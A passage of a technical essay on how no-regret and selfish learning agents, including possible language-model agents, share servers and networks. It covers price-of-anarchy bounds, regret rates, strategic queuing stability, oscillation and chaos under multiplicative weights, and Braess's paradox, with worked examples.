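Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008), in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, had already proved such bounds for several games separately. Their price of total anarchy is the average social cost of agents with vanishing regret, divided by the optimal cost. In atomic congestion games with linear delays, it equals the ordinary price of anarchy. Roughgarden's later theorem explains why and extends the result to any class of latency functions an operator allows. For each class, the worst-case ratio of social cost to the optimum is the same under no-regret play as at Nash equilibria where every agent makes a definite choice.

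The equilibrium bound doesn't carry over to learning agents in every restricted kind of game. If each atomic agent uses only one server, all agents have the same servers to choose from, and delays are affine, the price of anarchy is 4/3 when every agent makes a definite choice. No smoothness proof can give 4/3 here, because agents who choose at random can do worse. For example, two agents who toss coins to choose between two identical servers reach 3/2. For learning agents, the operator has to use the weaker bound of 5/2.

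The gap is much wider when the measure is the finishing time of the busiest server. Blum and colleagues show that on two links the ratio stays at 3/2, but on n links it grows at least in proportion to √n, far faster than under independent random choice. Suppose 100 agents share 100 identical servers. In each round, ten agents chosen at random all use one server, also chosen at random, and the other ninety have a server each. An agent's expected wait is 0.1·10 + 0.9·1 = 1.9 seconds. If it always used the same server, it would meet 0.99 other jobs there on average and wait 1.99 seconds, so it has no regret. But the busiest server has ten jobs in every round, compared with about four if agents chose independently at random and one if a planner assigned the jobs. Total delay is only 1.9 times the optimum. Ordinary learning agents are unlikely to arrive at such a coordinated pattern, but low regret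 alone does not rule it out.

Having low regret is also different from reacting to the latest state of the system. Blum and colleagues compare the two in "valid games", where the total value has diminishing returns and each agent receives at least what its presence adds. Choosing where to build facilities is one example. Agents with low regret achieve at least half the maximum welfare, even if any number of other participants behave arbitrarily, but agents who take turns making the best reply to the present situation can end up with about 1/n of the maximum, where n is the number of agents. Blum and colleagues warn that in some other games, adding participants who behave arbitrarily can make welfare arbitrarily bad.

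Piliouras and colleagues object that low regret permits irrational behaviour. They construct no-regret rules under which agents in the long run make only strictly dominated choices, where another choice would have been better whatever the others did. The upper bound still holds, but we can predict very little about what agents will do from a no-regret guarantee.

### How fast regret shrinks

With exponential weights, total regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, so average regret falls as 1/√T and halving it takes four times as many rounds. No learning rule can improve on this rate against an arbitrary sequence of costs. But when the costs come from other learning agents that all adjust in small steps, each round will be much like the last.

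"Optimistic" rules use this by treating the last round's payoffs as a forecast of the next round's and counting them twice. Regret then depends on how wrong the forecast is. *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) traces the progress since 2015, when Syrgkanis and colleagues showed that each agent's total regret need grow no faster than T^(1/4). Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich reduced this to log⁴ T in 2021, and Farina and colleagues reduced it to log T in 2022. *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* (Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina, 2025) kept the log T rate and made regret depend much less on the number of options.

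In August 2026, Liu and colleagues removed the dependence on T, so each agent's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long play continues. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism*, independently reached the same result, with a limit that grows as N³ log² K for N agents with K options each, instead of N²¹ log⁴ K. Both methods forecast from many earlier rounds instead of one. A naive version could amplify oscillations by a factor of 2ᴺ, so both discount older information to keep the forecast stable.

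The 2015 analysis was already enough to bound social cost, because the smoothness bound uses only the sum of all the agents' regrets, and the analysis keeps that sum below a constant. It could not bound each agent's regret separately, because one agent's large negative regret can offset another's large positive regret in the sum. The later results matter more to the individual user than to the operator.

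The constants are also large. For ten agents with two options each and costs between 0 and 1, the regret bound that Abbadi and colleagues prove is about 580,000. The standard bound for exponential weights stays below this for about the first hundred billion rounds. Both are upper bounds, and actual regret may be far lower.

The fast rates also require every agent to use the same rule and to learn after each round how well every option would have performed. Abbadi and colleagues note that constant regret is impossible without this full feedback, except in special cases. An agent that sends a job to one server usually learns only how long that server took. With K servers, its regret bound is then larger by a factor of roughly √K, so with 100 servers it needs about 100 times as many rounds to guarantee the same average regret.

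Large populations can delay the guarantee further. Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010) proved that low-regret play in non-atomic routing approaches an equilibrium, but the rate depends on the agents' regret and on the steepest slope of any latency function. Chotibut and colleagues show that, with enough agents, costs can stay high arbitrarily long before the guarantee takes effect, even if learning rates fall over time.

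### Agents that come and go

The no-regret proof compares each agent's choices with one fixed, planned choice. If agents keep arriving and leaving, the best assignment changes, so a choice that was right at the start may be useless later.

Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population*, study a population of n agents in which each agent leaves with probability p after every round and an arbitrary newcomer replaces it. They require each agent to have low *adaptive* regret, which means doing nearly as well as the best fixed choice over every interval of rounds, not just over the whole period. Learning rules can achieve this by giving less weight to the distant past.

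In some problems, replacing one agent changes the optimal assignment for everybody, and no learner could keep up with that. Lykouris and colleagues therefore use as their benchmark a nearly optimal assignment that changes little from round to round. For congestion games, they construct it using differential privacy, a technique designed to stop the output of a calculation from revealing any one person's data. Because the output hardly depends on any one agent's data, replacing that agent hardly changes the other agents' assignments.

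With this benchmark, large congestion games with linear delays stay close to the 5/2 bound even if 1/polylog(n) of the agents change in every round, where polylog(n) is some power of log n. A simpler approach is to announce every change and have all agents restart learning. Average regret is then about √(np), so keeping it near 0.1 allows only about one replacement across the population every 100 rounds.

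The improvement is impressive for very large n, but the permitted turnover is still low. In the version for large markets, staying within ε of the original bound requires p to be of order ε⁵/polylog(n). For ε = 0.1, an agent must remain for roughly 100,000 rounds on average, and the logarithmic factor makes the required stay even longer. An AI agent that starts up for one task, sends a few dozen requests and shuts down is present far too briefly for this guarantee to apply, unless it inherits what earlier agents learned.

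### Jobs that come back

So far, each round has been a fresh game. On a real server pool, a job that fails to get service usually returns and competes again, so a bad round makes the next one more crowded. Gaitonde and Tardos model this with selfish queues in *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems* (2020). In each round, each queue receives a new job with a fixed probability, its arrival rate. Every queue with jobs waiting sends the oldest to a server of its choice. Each server attempts one of the jobs it receives and completes it with a fixed probability, its service rate. Jobs that aren't completed go back to their queues.

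A ratio of average delays is of little use if the backlog can grow forever. Gaitonde and Tardos instead ask how much capacity keeps the system stable, meaning that the expected backlog stays below a fixed limit for all time. A central scheduler can do this if, for every k, the k fastest servers can together complete more jobs than the k busiest queues receive. When the queues use no-regret learning instead, the system is stable if a central scheduler could handle double the arrival rates and servers always attempt the oldest job first. No factor below 2 is enough in general.

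The factor of 2 comes from considering the queues with old jobs over a long stretch of rounds. Whenever a server isn't attempting an old job, any queue with an old job would have had priority there. Low regret therefore means the queue must have cleared nearly as many jobs wherever it did go as it would have cleared at that server in those rounds. If a server could complete 100 jobs over the whole stretch and spends 30 of those on old ones, a queue with old jobs must have cleared about 70. By matching each server with one such queue, Gaitonde and Tardos show that the system clears old jobs at no less than half its full capacity.

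Gaitonde and Tardos (2020) give an example of what goes wrong with less capacity in *Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems*. Two queues each have an arrival rate of 0.51. The fast server always completes a job, and the slow one does so with probability 0.49. If both queues always use the fast server and leave the slow one idle, each clears about 0.5 jobs per round. That is more than the 0.49 it would get from the slow server, so neither queue has any regret. But 1.02 jobs arrive per round and only 1 leaves, so the backlog reaches about 200 jobs after 10,000 rounds and keeps growing.

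If one queue occasionally used the slow server, both queues would be stable. The other queue would face less competition at the fast server and clear its jobs sooner. The first queue would then hold the older job more often, so it would win more often when it did use the fast server. A queue following a no-regret rule cannot learn this, because the rule scores each round separately, and by that measure the slow server is worse.

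Gaitonde and Tardos therefore consider patient queues, each of which picks fixed probabilities for the servers to minimise the long-run growth of its own backlog. At every Nash equilibrium between such queues, the system needs at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the capacity a scheduler would need. The worst case has equal numbers of identical queues and servers, with every queue choosing at random. When there are many servers, about 1/e of them receive no job in a given round, so the system uses only 63% of its capacity. This bound is better than the factor of 2, but it again assumes that the agents have reached an equilibrium.

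Both results depend on servers giving priority to the oldest job. If servers instead pick at random among the jobs they receive, queues with few jobs can crowd the best servers and keep busy queues from clearing their own jobs. The extra capacity needed then grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of queues, even if the queues are patient.

A very small buffer removes the need for priority. Abel, Martín Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems with Small Buffers*, let each server hold one job and keep working on it in later rounds. They proved that if no arrival rate exceeds 1/2, a total capacity of three times the total arrival rate is enough, and twice may be necessary. Palma Foster and Tardos (2026), in *Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge*, found the exact factor. If the highest arrival rate is a, total capacity must exceed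 1/(1 − a) times the total arrival rate. This factor is 2 for a = 1/2, 1.11 for a = 0.1, and 1.01 for a = 0.01.

In rough outline, if a queue is falling behind, servers accept its jobs in less than a fraction a of the rounds. No server can have been idle for a larger fraction than that, or the queue would regret not using it. Every server is therefore busy for at least a fraction 1 − a of the rounds. If that much work exceeds the total arrivals, the backlog must shrink. This holds whichever job a server accepts when several arrive together.

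This is the most encouraging result in the area for an operator serving many small agents, because learning agents then need hardly more capacity than a central scheduler would. A single large agent does less well. With two servers that each complete a job with probability 1/3 per round, a queue that alternates between them can place 0.56 jobs per round, while a no-regret queue may place only 0.5. Palma Foster and Tardos prove that a no-regret queue always achieves at least 77% of the best possible rate. In their simulations, the standard learning rule EXP3 settled close to the theoretical worst case for a no-regret queue. Backlogs could grow large early on, while the queue was still exploring.

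Penalties for lateness are another way to keep a system stable. *Strategic Behavior and No-Regret Learning in Queueing Systems* (Baudin, Scarsini and Venel, 2023) models agents that prefer to send their jobs as late as possible but are penalized if a job misses its deadline. Agents using a variant of exponential weights keep the system stable if the penalty is high enough, but the penalty required depends on the total number of jobs in the system.

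### Do language models have low regret?

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) reported encouraging results for language models. Its experiments covered costs that changed arbitrarily, costs that changed only within limits, and both well-known and randomly generated games. They focused on full feedback, where an agent sees the cost of every option, including those it didn't choose. This is easier to learn from than the agent's own waiting time alone, so the results may not carry over to shared infrastructure.

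The smoothness bound applies to any agents with low regret, whatever the reason, so an operator doesn't need to know how a language model makes its choices. An operator that has logs of every server's load and knows the latency functions can calculate how long each agent would have waited elsewhere, and hence its regret over the logged period. For atomic agents and affine delays, the average social cost over that period is at most 2.5 times the optimum plus 1.5 times the total regret.

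Such a check would expose copies of one model that all make the same choice. Suppose ten copies all use one of two identical servers in odd rounds and the other in even rounds. If each server takes as many seconds as it has jobs, every copy waits 10 seconds. A copy that had stayed on one server would have waited 10 seconds in half the rounds and 1 second in the rest, an average of 5.5, so each copy has a regret of 4.5 seconds per round. The check would not catch the two queues that both keep using the fast server, because neither has any regret. The operator has to monitor the backlog to detect that problem.

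## When do learning agents oscillate, and what does it cost?

In a congestion game, whenever one agent switches to a better choice while the others stay put, a number describing the whole system, called the potential, falls. Selfish agents that switch one at a time therefore eventually stop switching. If many switch at once, the potential may not fall, and the agents can keep oscillating.

### One move at a time

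That number is the potential, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. For each resource, add up the delay it would have with one user, with two, and so on up to its present number of users. Then add the results for all the resources:

Φ = Σₑ [cₑ(1) + cₑ(2) + … + cₑ(xₑ)]

Here xₑ is the number of agents using resource e and cₑ is its latency function. When an agent switches resources, Φ loses a term equal to the agent's old delay and gains one equal to its new delay. Φ therefore changes by the same amount as the agent's delay, so every selfish improvement lowers it. There are finitely many ways to assign agents to resources, and none can recur while Φ keeps falling, so the moves must end. They can end only at a Nash equilibrium.

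In the earlier example, where three agents all use the same one of three identical servers, Φ is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. One agent moves to an empty server, cutting its wait from 3 seconds to 1, and Φ falls to 4. Another moves to the last empty server, cutting its wait from 2 seconds to 1, and Φ falls to 3. No agent can then shorten its wait by moving.

Total delay also falls in this example, but selfish moves can increase it. In the earlier game, ten agents chose between a fast server that took k/10 of a second with k agents on it and a slow one that took a full second. The potential Φ is 6.5 under the planner's even split and 5.5 with all ten agents on the fast server, so selfish moves lead away from the optimum. For affine delays, the increase is limited because Φ is always between half the total delay and all of it. If agents start from the planner's assignment and improve one at a time, Φ cannot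 rise, so they end with at most twice the optimal total delay.

Rosenthal's argument doesn't limit the number of moves, which can grow exponentially with the size of the game. In *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (2004), Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved that finding an equilibrium of this kind is PLS-complete in general. PLS is a class of problems that ask for a solution no small change can improve, and an efficient method for any PLS-complete problem would efficiently solve every problem in the class. But they also found that a central computer can find an equilibrium efficiently when all agents travel between the same two points in a network.

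### Slow learning and bad equilibria

Learning agents usually adjust at the same time, but the potential still tends to fall if each agent changes its probabilities only slightly in every round. Piliouras and colleagues recount a 2009 result by Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos on multiplicative weights, a version of the exponential weights rule. In the limit of very small steps, agents using this rule in congestion games escape unstable random equilibria from almost every starting point, and typically each settle on one choice.

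Two agents tossing coins to choose between two identical servers show why. If one agent becomes slightly more likely to choose server 1, the other does better on server 2, and as it shifts there, server 1 becomes even more attractive to the first. This continues until each agent has its own server, and the expected total delay falls from 3 seconds to 2. The coin-toss equilibrium is a saddle point of the potential, which rises in some directions from it and falls in others.

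The same is true of the equilibria behind the 5/2 bound. In the circle of three agents described earlier, each agent is indifferent between its two home servers and the three servers elsewhere if both other agents are using servers elsewhere. If either of them uses its home servers even 10% of the time, the agent saves 0.2 seconds by switching to its own. The potential is 12 at the bad equilibrium and stays at 12 when one agent switches to its home servers. It falls to 10 when a second agent switches and to 6 when all three have switched. The bad equilibrium therefore maximizes the potential, and slow-learning agents move away from it. In the other standard example, which has four agents, learners that pass near the bad equilibrium slow down before moving on to the optimum.

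Piliouras and colleagues conclude that worst-case bounds overstate the welfare loss from slow learners. They prove this for the standard examples and expect it to hold for other games built to attain the bounds. Slightly changing the costs could make a bad equilibrium stable, but only a negligible share of starting points would then lead to it.

Slow learners can still settle at a bad equilibrium in other games. In one example, two agents each wait 1 second at one equilibrium and w seconds at the other, so the price of anarchy is w, which can be arbitrarily large. With w = 2, agents that start from random probabilities reach the worse equilibrium 26% of the time, and the average wait is 1.26 times the optimum. For any w, this average stays below twice the optimum.

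The 5/2 bound doesn't cover that game because, as in the earlier counterexample, its latency functions have negative intercepts. Real machines can have such latency functions too. For example, a machine that needs one second for each task and one second of setup between tasks takes 2x − 1 seconds to serve x users with one task each, so a second user raises the delay from 1 second to 3.

Even the average ratio has no upper limit if every wait can shift by the same amount. With w = 2, subtracting 0.99 seconds from every outcome reduces the waits at the two equilibria to 0.01 and 1.01 seconds. The differences between the agents' options stay the same, so the agents behave as before, but the average ratio jumps from 1.26 to about 27. The worse equilibrium still makes each agent wait one extra second. For systems like this, an operator would learn more from the loss in seconds than from the ratio.

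### When everyone adjusts at once

The potential argument fails if agents take large steps together. Chotibut and colleagues show this with two servers and a very large number of small agents. Each agent uses multiplicative weights with a fixed step ε, so after each round it multiplies a server's weight by 1 − ε for every second of delay there. If ε = 0.1 and one server is ten seconds slower, its weight falls by about 65% relative to the other's.

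Let x be the fraction of agents on server 1, with the rest on server 2. The delays are Ax on server 1 and B(1 − x) on server 2, where A and B are the delays each server would have if every agent used it. The delays are equal when x equals b = B/(A + B). This equilibrium also minimises total delay, so the price of anarchy is 1.

After each round, the odds x/(1 − x) are multiplied by e^(−a(x − b)), where

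a = (A + B) · ln(1/(1 − ε))

Converting the odds back into a fraction gives the rule for the next round:

x′ = x / (x + (1 − x)·e^(a(x − b)))

The number a combines the level of demand with how strongly agents react. To see what happens near equilibrium, suppose x is too high by a small amount d. The logarithm of the odds then falls by a·d. Near b, a change in the log-odds changes x by b(1 − b) times as much, so x falls by a·b(1 − b)·d. The new gap is d multiplied by

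1 − a·b(1 − b)

This is the slope of the map at equilibrium. If it is between 0 and 1, the gap shrinks steadily. If it is between −1 and 0, the crowd overshoots each time, but by less and less. If it is below −1, each overshoot is bigger than the last. The equilibrium therefore becomes unstable when a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)), which is 8 for two identical servers.

For example, suppose ε = 0.1 and each of two identical servers would take 20 seconds if every agent used it. Then a is about 4.2 and the slope is −0.05. If 90% of the agents start on server 1, its share falls to 63% in the next round and 49.6% in the one after, then rises to 50%, where everyone waits 10 seconds.

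Now triple the traffic, so that a server with everyone on it takes 60 seconds. Agents follow the same rule, but a is now 12.6 and the slope is −2.2. Starting from an almost perfect split, the share on server 1 in successive rounds is

51%, 48%, 55%, 40%, 70%, 16%, 93%, 6%, 94%

From then on, nearly all the agents alternate between the two servers together. The average wait is 53.5 seconds, 1.78 times the 30 seconds at equilibrium, even though the system's price of anarchy is 1, the best possible value. Each agent responds sensibly to the delays it saw, but the others saw the same delays and respond the same way. Copies of one language model could switch together for similar reasons.

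Chotibut and colleagues prove that for identical servers this happens from almost every starting point once a exceeds 8. The share settles into a two-round cycle between σ and 1 − σ, where

(σ/(1 − σ))² = e^(a(σ − 1/2))

As a grows, σ approaches zero and the average wait approaches twice the optimum, the worst value possible with these two servers. The loss sets in abruptly. Below the threshold, which is 38 seconds in this example, the long-run loss is zero. At 40 seconds, the crowd already swings between about 31% and 69%, and the average wait is 15% above the optimum.

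The result extends to any number of servers, and to groups of agents with different step sizes, which can produce complicated swings in simulations. It also extends to atomic agents, but only if they all start with the same probabilities and learn the expected delay on every server in each round. Chotibut and colleagues chose that starting point to show that chaos is possible, so the theorem doesn't establish how often a real pool of large agents would oscillate.

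### Chaos behind a steady average

When the servers differ, the equilibrium split is uneven and the threshold is higher, at 9.5 for a 70:30 split and 22 for a 90:10 split. In simulations of the 70:30 case, rising demand produces a two-round cycle, then a four-round cycle, and eventually shares that never repeat. With a 61:39 split, two different cycles can exist at the same level of demand, so the long-run cost depends on where the agents started.

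For any uneven split, Chotibut and colleagues prove that enough demand leads to Li–Yorke chaos. This means there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two histories repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate again. They prove this by finding a cycle that repeats every three rounds, which is known to imply cycles of every other length. The result doesn't show that most starting points behave chaotically, and at some levels of demand a simple cycle attracts nearly all of them.

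Piliouras and colleagues show that a different learning rule can produce the same effect. One server always takes 2/3 of a second, while the other gets slower as its share x rises, gently up to 70% and steeply after that. In each round, the agents subtract from x the second server's delay minus the first's, in seconds. Starting at 10%, the share goes to 70%, then 90%, then back to 10%. It never reaches the equilibrium at 74%, and this three-round cycle again implies chaos.

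Averages can hide such swings. In the model with linear delays, the long-run average share on server 1 is exactly b, however large the swings. The log-odds are a running total of −a(x − b), and they stay bounded because x never gets arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, so the average of x − b must tend to zero. An operator who looked only at daily average loads would see two balanced servers, even if almost all the traffic was moving back and forth every few seconds. The agents can't detect the swings from their average delays either, because these are the same on both servers, so they never learn to prefer one.

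The cost depends on the variance of the share instead:

average cost / optimal cost = 1 + variance / (b(1 − b))

In the 60-second example, the variance is 0.196 and b(1 − b) is 0.25, which gives the ratio of 1.78 again.

### Why the no-regret bound still holds

A factor of 1.78 is consistent with the theorem that no-regret agents do no worse than 4/3 of the optimum in non-atomic games with affine delays, because these agents have a lot of regret. Chotibut and colleagues prove that their average regret per round tends to (A + B) times the variance of the share, which is 120 × 0.196, or 23.5 seconds, in the example. An agent that had stayed on either server would have waited 30 seconds on average instead of 53.5. With this much regret, the smoothness bound on the average wait is (30 + 23.5)/(3/4), or 71 seconds, which is above the actual 53.5.

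An agent could do better still by choosing whichever server was crowded in the previous round, since that server is about to empty. It would wait only 3.4 seconds. A few agents could exploit this pattern, but if enough did, the cycle would change. Perfectly regular oscillation is therefore less plausible for agents that can predict one another than for agents that follow a fixed rule.

Multiplicative weights is a no-regret rule only if the step shrinks as the number of rounds grows. A common choice is ε = 1/√n in round n. In the 60-second example, a then stays above 8 for about 240 rounds. With ten times the traffic, it stays above 8 for about 23,000 rounds, because the delay is ten times as long and the step must be a tenth the size. If demand grows in proportion to √n, the system can remain unstable forever. Chotibut and colleagues complain that researchers often hide this problem by rescaling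 delays so that the worst possible one is 1. Regret then looks small because it is measured in a unit that might be as long as the worst traffic jam a city could produce.

Play can be just as erratic when regret is low. Piliouras and colleagues construct a game with six agents and two options each, in which average regret falls as quickly as 1/T over a period of length T while the agents' probabilities of choosing each option move chaotically. The chaos requires the agents to start in perfectly matched pairs. After a tiny disturbance, they end up in one of several regular cycles instead, and still do not reach an equilibrium.

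### Steeper delays

For linear delays, oscillation at worst doubles the total delay. Piliouras and colleagues extend the analysis to two identical servers whose delay is proportional to xᵖ, where x is the load, and find that the total delay is at worst 2ᵖ times the optimum. When everyone crowds onto one server, its load is twice the equilibrium load, so its delay is 2ᵖ times as long. For degree 4, the total delay can approach 16 times the optimum. The worst equilibrium on any non-atomic network with delays of this degree has a total delay only 2.151 times the optimum, and on these two servers the equilibrium is optimal.

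Steeper delays also make the equilibrium easier to upset. If D is the delay at equilibrium and s = ln(1/(1 − ε)) is the size of the agents' reaction to each second of delay, the slope at equilibrium is

1 − p·D·s

The system becomes unstable when D exceeds 2/(p·s). With ε = 0.1, this threshold is 19 seconds for linear delays and 4.7 seconds for degree 4.

Staying below this threshold may not be enough, because it guarantees only that small imbalances die out. For degree 4, the equation that Piliouras and colleagues derive for the two-round cycle also has solutions somewhat below the threshold. Suppose the equilibrium delay is 4.2 seconds. If 51% of agents start on one server, the agents gradually settle at an even split. But with the same servers and agents, if 90% start there, perhaps because the other server has just restarted, that server's share ends up alternating between about 6% and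 94%. The average wait is then about 50 seconds, or 12 times the optimum.

### Smaller steps and slower agents

The natural defence of the classical bounds is that agents should take smaller steps. In the 60-second example, reducing ε from 10% to 6% brings a below 8, and the crowd converges to the equilibrium. At about 3.3% the slope is zero, so small imbalances disappear almost immediately. Piliouras and colleagues accept that a suitable step size exists, but argue that independent agents couldn't be expected to find it. The right value depends on how steeply delays rise and on total demand, which is hard to predict.

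A step s small enough to be safe at the busiest time makes agents adjust very slowly at other times. Suppose delays are linear and the equilibrium delay is 300 seconds at the peak. Setting s to 1/300 makes the slope zero at the peak. In a quiet period when the equilibrium delay is 3 seconds, the slope is 0.99. Agents then need about 69 rounds to halve an imbalance, so short-lived agents would hardly respond at all.

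Regret can take much longer to fall when there are many servers. If m identical servers have delays of degree p, putting everyone on one server makes its delay mᵖ times the equilibrium delay, and standard no-regret guarantees must cover this case. Piliouras and colleagues estimate that bringing regret down to a fixed fraction of the equilibrium cost takes step sizes of order 1/mᵖ and on the order of m²ᵖ rounds. For ten servers and degree 4, that is about 100 million rounds, ignoring constant factors.

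Agents could avoid some of this by dividing each delay by the average delay they have recently seen. In the example with two identical servers, the equilibrium delay D then drops out of the stability condition, and any step below 2/p satisfies it at every level of demand. This weakens the objection that agents would need to know the total demand. They would still have to guess how steeply delays rise, and most agents would have to follow a similar rule, because one cautious agent can't stabilise the others.

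Learning too slowly also hurts performance in practice. Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations by Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan in which 20 devices chose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and EXP3, its counterpart for agents that see only the result of their own choice, failed to settle and did worse than simple greedy rules. Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan attributed EXP3's poor performance mainly to how slowly it stabilises.

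## When does adding capacity or information make everyone worse off?

Doubling the capacity of every queue makes selfish routing at least as good as a planner's routing was before. But adding a single link can slow everyone down. The mathematician Dietrich Braess published the first example of this effect, now called Braess's paradox, in 1968.

### Eighteen agents and a bridge

Several experiments on the paradox use a network in which 18 agents travel from the same start to the same finish. The upper route begins with a congestible link, which costs each user 10 times the number of agents on it, and ends with a fixed link, which always costs 210. The lower route has a fixed link followed by a congestible one. At equilibrium, nine agents take each route, and each agent has a cost of 10·9 + 210 = 300.

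A zero-cost one-way bridge now opens from the middle of the upper route to the middle of the lower one. An agent that crosses it uses both congestible links and neither fixed link. An agent on the upper route can keep its first link, which costs 90, and become the tenth user of the other congestible link, which then costs 100. This lowers its total cost from 300 to 190. Other agents also switch until all 18 cross the bridge, and each agent's cost rises to 180 + 180 = 360.

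No agent gains by switching back to an old route alone, since either one would now cost it 180 + 210 = 390. Crossing the bridge is the lowest-cost choice whatever the others do, because it replaces a fixed link that costs 210 with a congestible link that costs at most 10·18 = 180, saving the agent at least 30.

The harm comes from the cost that each crossing adds for other agents. The first agent to cross saves 110 and adds 10 to the cost of each of the nine agents already on the lower congestible link, so the group gains 20. The last agent to cross saves 30 but adds a total of 170 to the costs of the other 17. A planner would let only two to four agents use the bridge, which would lower the average cost to 297.8. The bridge therefore improves the optimum by less than 1% but makes the equilibrium 20% worse, and the price of anarchy rises from 1 to 1.21.

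Low regret does not protect the agents here. In every round, an agent loses at least 30 more by staying off the bridge than by taking it, so an agent with an average regret of 3 can stay off it in at most a tenth of the rounds. As regret shrinks, play has to approach the outcome in which every agent loses 360.

### How much traffic it takes

The bridge does harm only in a middle range of traffic. Let n be the total traffic, and suppose the agents are small enough that whole numbers don't matter. Without the bridge, everyone pays 5n + 210. With it, the outcome depends on n:

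- Up to n = 21, everyone crosses the bridge and pays 20n. This is less than 5n + 210 if n is below 14 and more if n is above 14.
- Between 21 and 42, agents use all three routes. Each congestible link carries 21 units and costs 210, the same as a fixed link, so everyone pays 420. This is still more than 5n + 210.
- From 42 upwards, the congestible links are so busy that nobody wants to use two of them. The bridge stays empty and makes no difference.

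Pas and Principio (1997), in *Braess' paradox*, showed that the network Braess used has such a range for any given set of delay functions. Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game*, point out that with only ten agents in the network above, the bridge would reduce each agent's cost from 260 to 200. A new link that helps everyone when an operator tests it in light traffic may therefore start to do harm as traffic grows.

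These calculations assume that agents have reached an equilibrium. *Exploring the Braess Paradox* (Lassarre, Schadschneider and Tordeux, 2025) derived the harmful range for a closed network with constant demand, then simulated drivers who chose routes in real time. The simulated results differed from the equilibrium prediction, particularly under heavy congestion.

The paradox also differs from induced demand, in which new capacity attracts new traffic. Veitch Lister's *Braess's paradox and generated traffic* explains that Braess's example only reroutes a fixed amount of traffic. Expanding a real server pool could cause both effects.

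### How severe it can be

In the network above, the added link does the most harm at n = 21, where it raises everyone's delay from 315 to 420, a factor of exactly 4/3. No added link can raise total delay by a larger factor when agents are very small and delays are affine. A planner can always leave the new link unused, so the optimal total delay with the link is no more than the equilibrium total delay without it. By the bound on the price of anarchy, the total delay at the new equilibrium is at most 4/3 of that optimum.

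Adding a link can do more harm when delays rise more steeply with load. Suppose one unit of traffic uses the same layout, each congestible link takes xᵖ seconds at load x, and each fixed link takes one second. Without the bridge, half the traffic takes each route, and each trip takes 1 + (1/2)ᵖ seconds. With the bridge, all the traffic crosses it, and each trip takes 2 seconds. The ratio of the second time to the first is again 4/3 for p = 1, rises to 1.88 for p = 4, and approaches 2 as p grows. The harm can be greater still in larger networks. *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium* (Milchtaich, 2006) cites proofs that the largest possible saving from removing links increases with the number of junctions and the number of links removed.

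Cohen and Kelly constructed a version with queues in 1990. In an example with the same structure, ten jobs arrive per second, and each can take one of two routes. One route goes through queue A and then over a connection that takes 2 seconds. The other goes over another 2-second connection and then through queue B. Each queue can process ten jobs per second, so its average delay is 1/(10 − x) seconds when x jobs arrive per second. At equilibrium, each queue receives five jobs per second and adds an average delay of 0.2 seconds, so a job takes 2.2 seconds on average.

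Suppose an engineer now adds a one-second connection from queue A to queue B. At first, a job that uses it takes 0.2 + 1 + 0.2 = 1.4 seconds, so agents switch to it. At the new equilibrium, eight jobs per second use the new connection and one uses each old route. Each queue then receives nine jobs per second and delays each job by one second, so every job takes 3 seconds in total, 36% longer than before. The queues run at 90% of capacity instead of 50%, although jobs arrive at the same rate as before. An operator who looked only at utilisation might conclude that the system needed more connections.

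### Which networks are immune

Milchtaich proved that the paradox cannot occur in a series-parallel network, whatever the delays, if the agents are very small and identical and share one origin and one destination. A series-parallel network can be built from single links by repeatedly joining pieces end to end or side by side. Equivalently, no two routes use the same link in opposite directions, even if every link is open both ways. The 18-agent network is not series-parallel because, with every link open both ways, one route could cross the bridge from the upper side to the lower side and another could cross it in reverse.

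A pool in which each job uses one server is series-parallel, so adding a server to it cannot make such agents worse off. The same is true of a pipeline in which each job chooses one server for its first stage and another for its second. Added capacity can do harm in networks that let agents switch from one partly completed route to another.

Selfish choices can be inefficient even in a network where the paradox cannot occur. Milchtaich gives an example in which visitors to a seaside town choose between two beaches on Saturday and again on Sunday. The near beach costs each visitor 2x, where x is the fraction of visitors who go there, and the far one costs 2 + x, where x is the fraction who go to that one. Everyone goes to the near beach on both days, at a total cost of 4 each. If half of them went to the far beach on Saturday and the other half on Sunday, each visitor's total cost would be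 3.5. But closing a beach or raising the cost of visiting it could not make everyone better off, because the network is series-parallel.

In a network that isn't immune, making a link slower can help as much as removing it. In another of Milchtaich's examples, a route over three fast roads takes 21 minutes at equilibrium. If the connecting road deteriorates until it is as slow as the alternatives, drivers stop using it and the journey takes 20 minutes.

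When users differ in how much each delay harms them, the guarantee holds only for networks in which every route has a link that no other route uses. A single server pool still meets this condition, but a two-stage pipeline with a choice of servers at each stage does not.

### How common it is, and how hard to find

Estimates of how often Braess's paradox occurs vary widely. Steinberg and Zangwill (1983) concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, adding a route is about as likely to cause the paradox as not. Zverovich (2018) calculated that its probability is typically below 10% in the classical four-junction network with randomly chosen delay functions. Valiant and Roughgarden (2006) proved that in random networks with random affine delays, at a suitable level of traffic, the probability that removing some set of links would reduce delay approaches 1 as the network grows.

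The small-network and large-network results are compatible. A four-junction network has only one bridge that could do harm, but the number of sets of links grows exponentially with the size of the network, and only one of those sets has to be harmful. The theorem for large networks does not imply that a particular new link is likely to slow traffic. Real data-centre networks also aren't random, and an engineer may have built one to be series-parallel.

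Finding the harmful links is difficult. The equilibrium for one layout is easy to compute when delays are known and agents are small, but a network with 30 links has more than a billion subsets of links to try. Roughgarden proved in 2006 that detecting the paradox is computationally hard in general, so no efficient method is likely to work on every network. An operator can still simulate removing each link in turn, which takes only 30 calculations for 30 links. That would find the bridge in the 18-agent network, but it could miss cases where several links must be removed together.

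### People on the bridge

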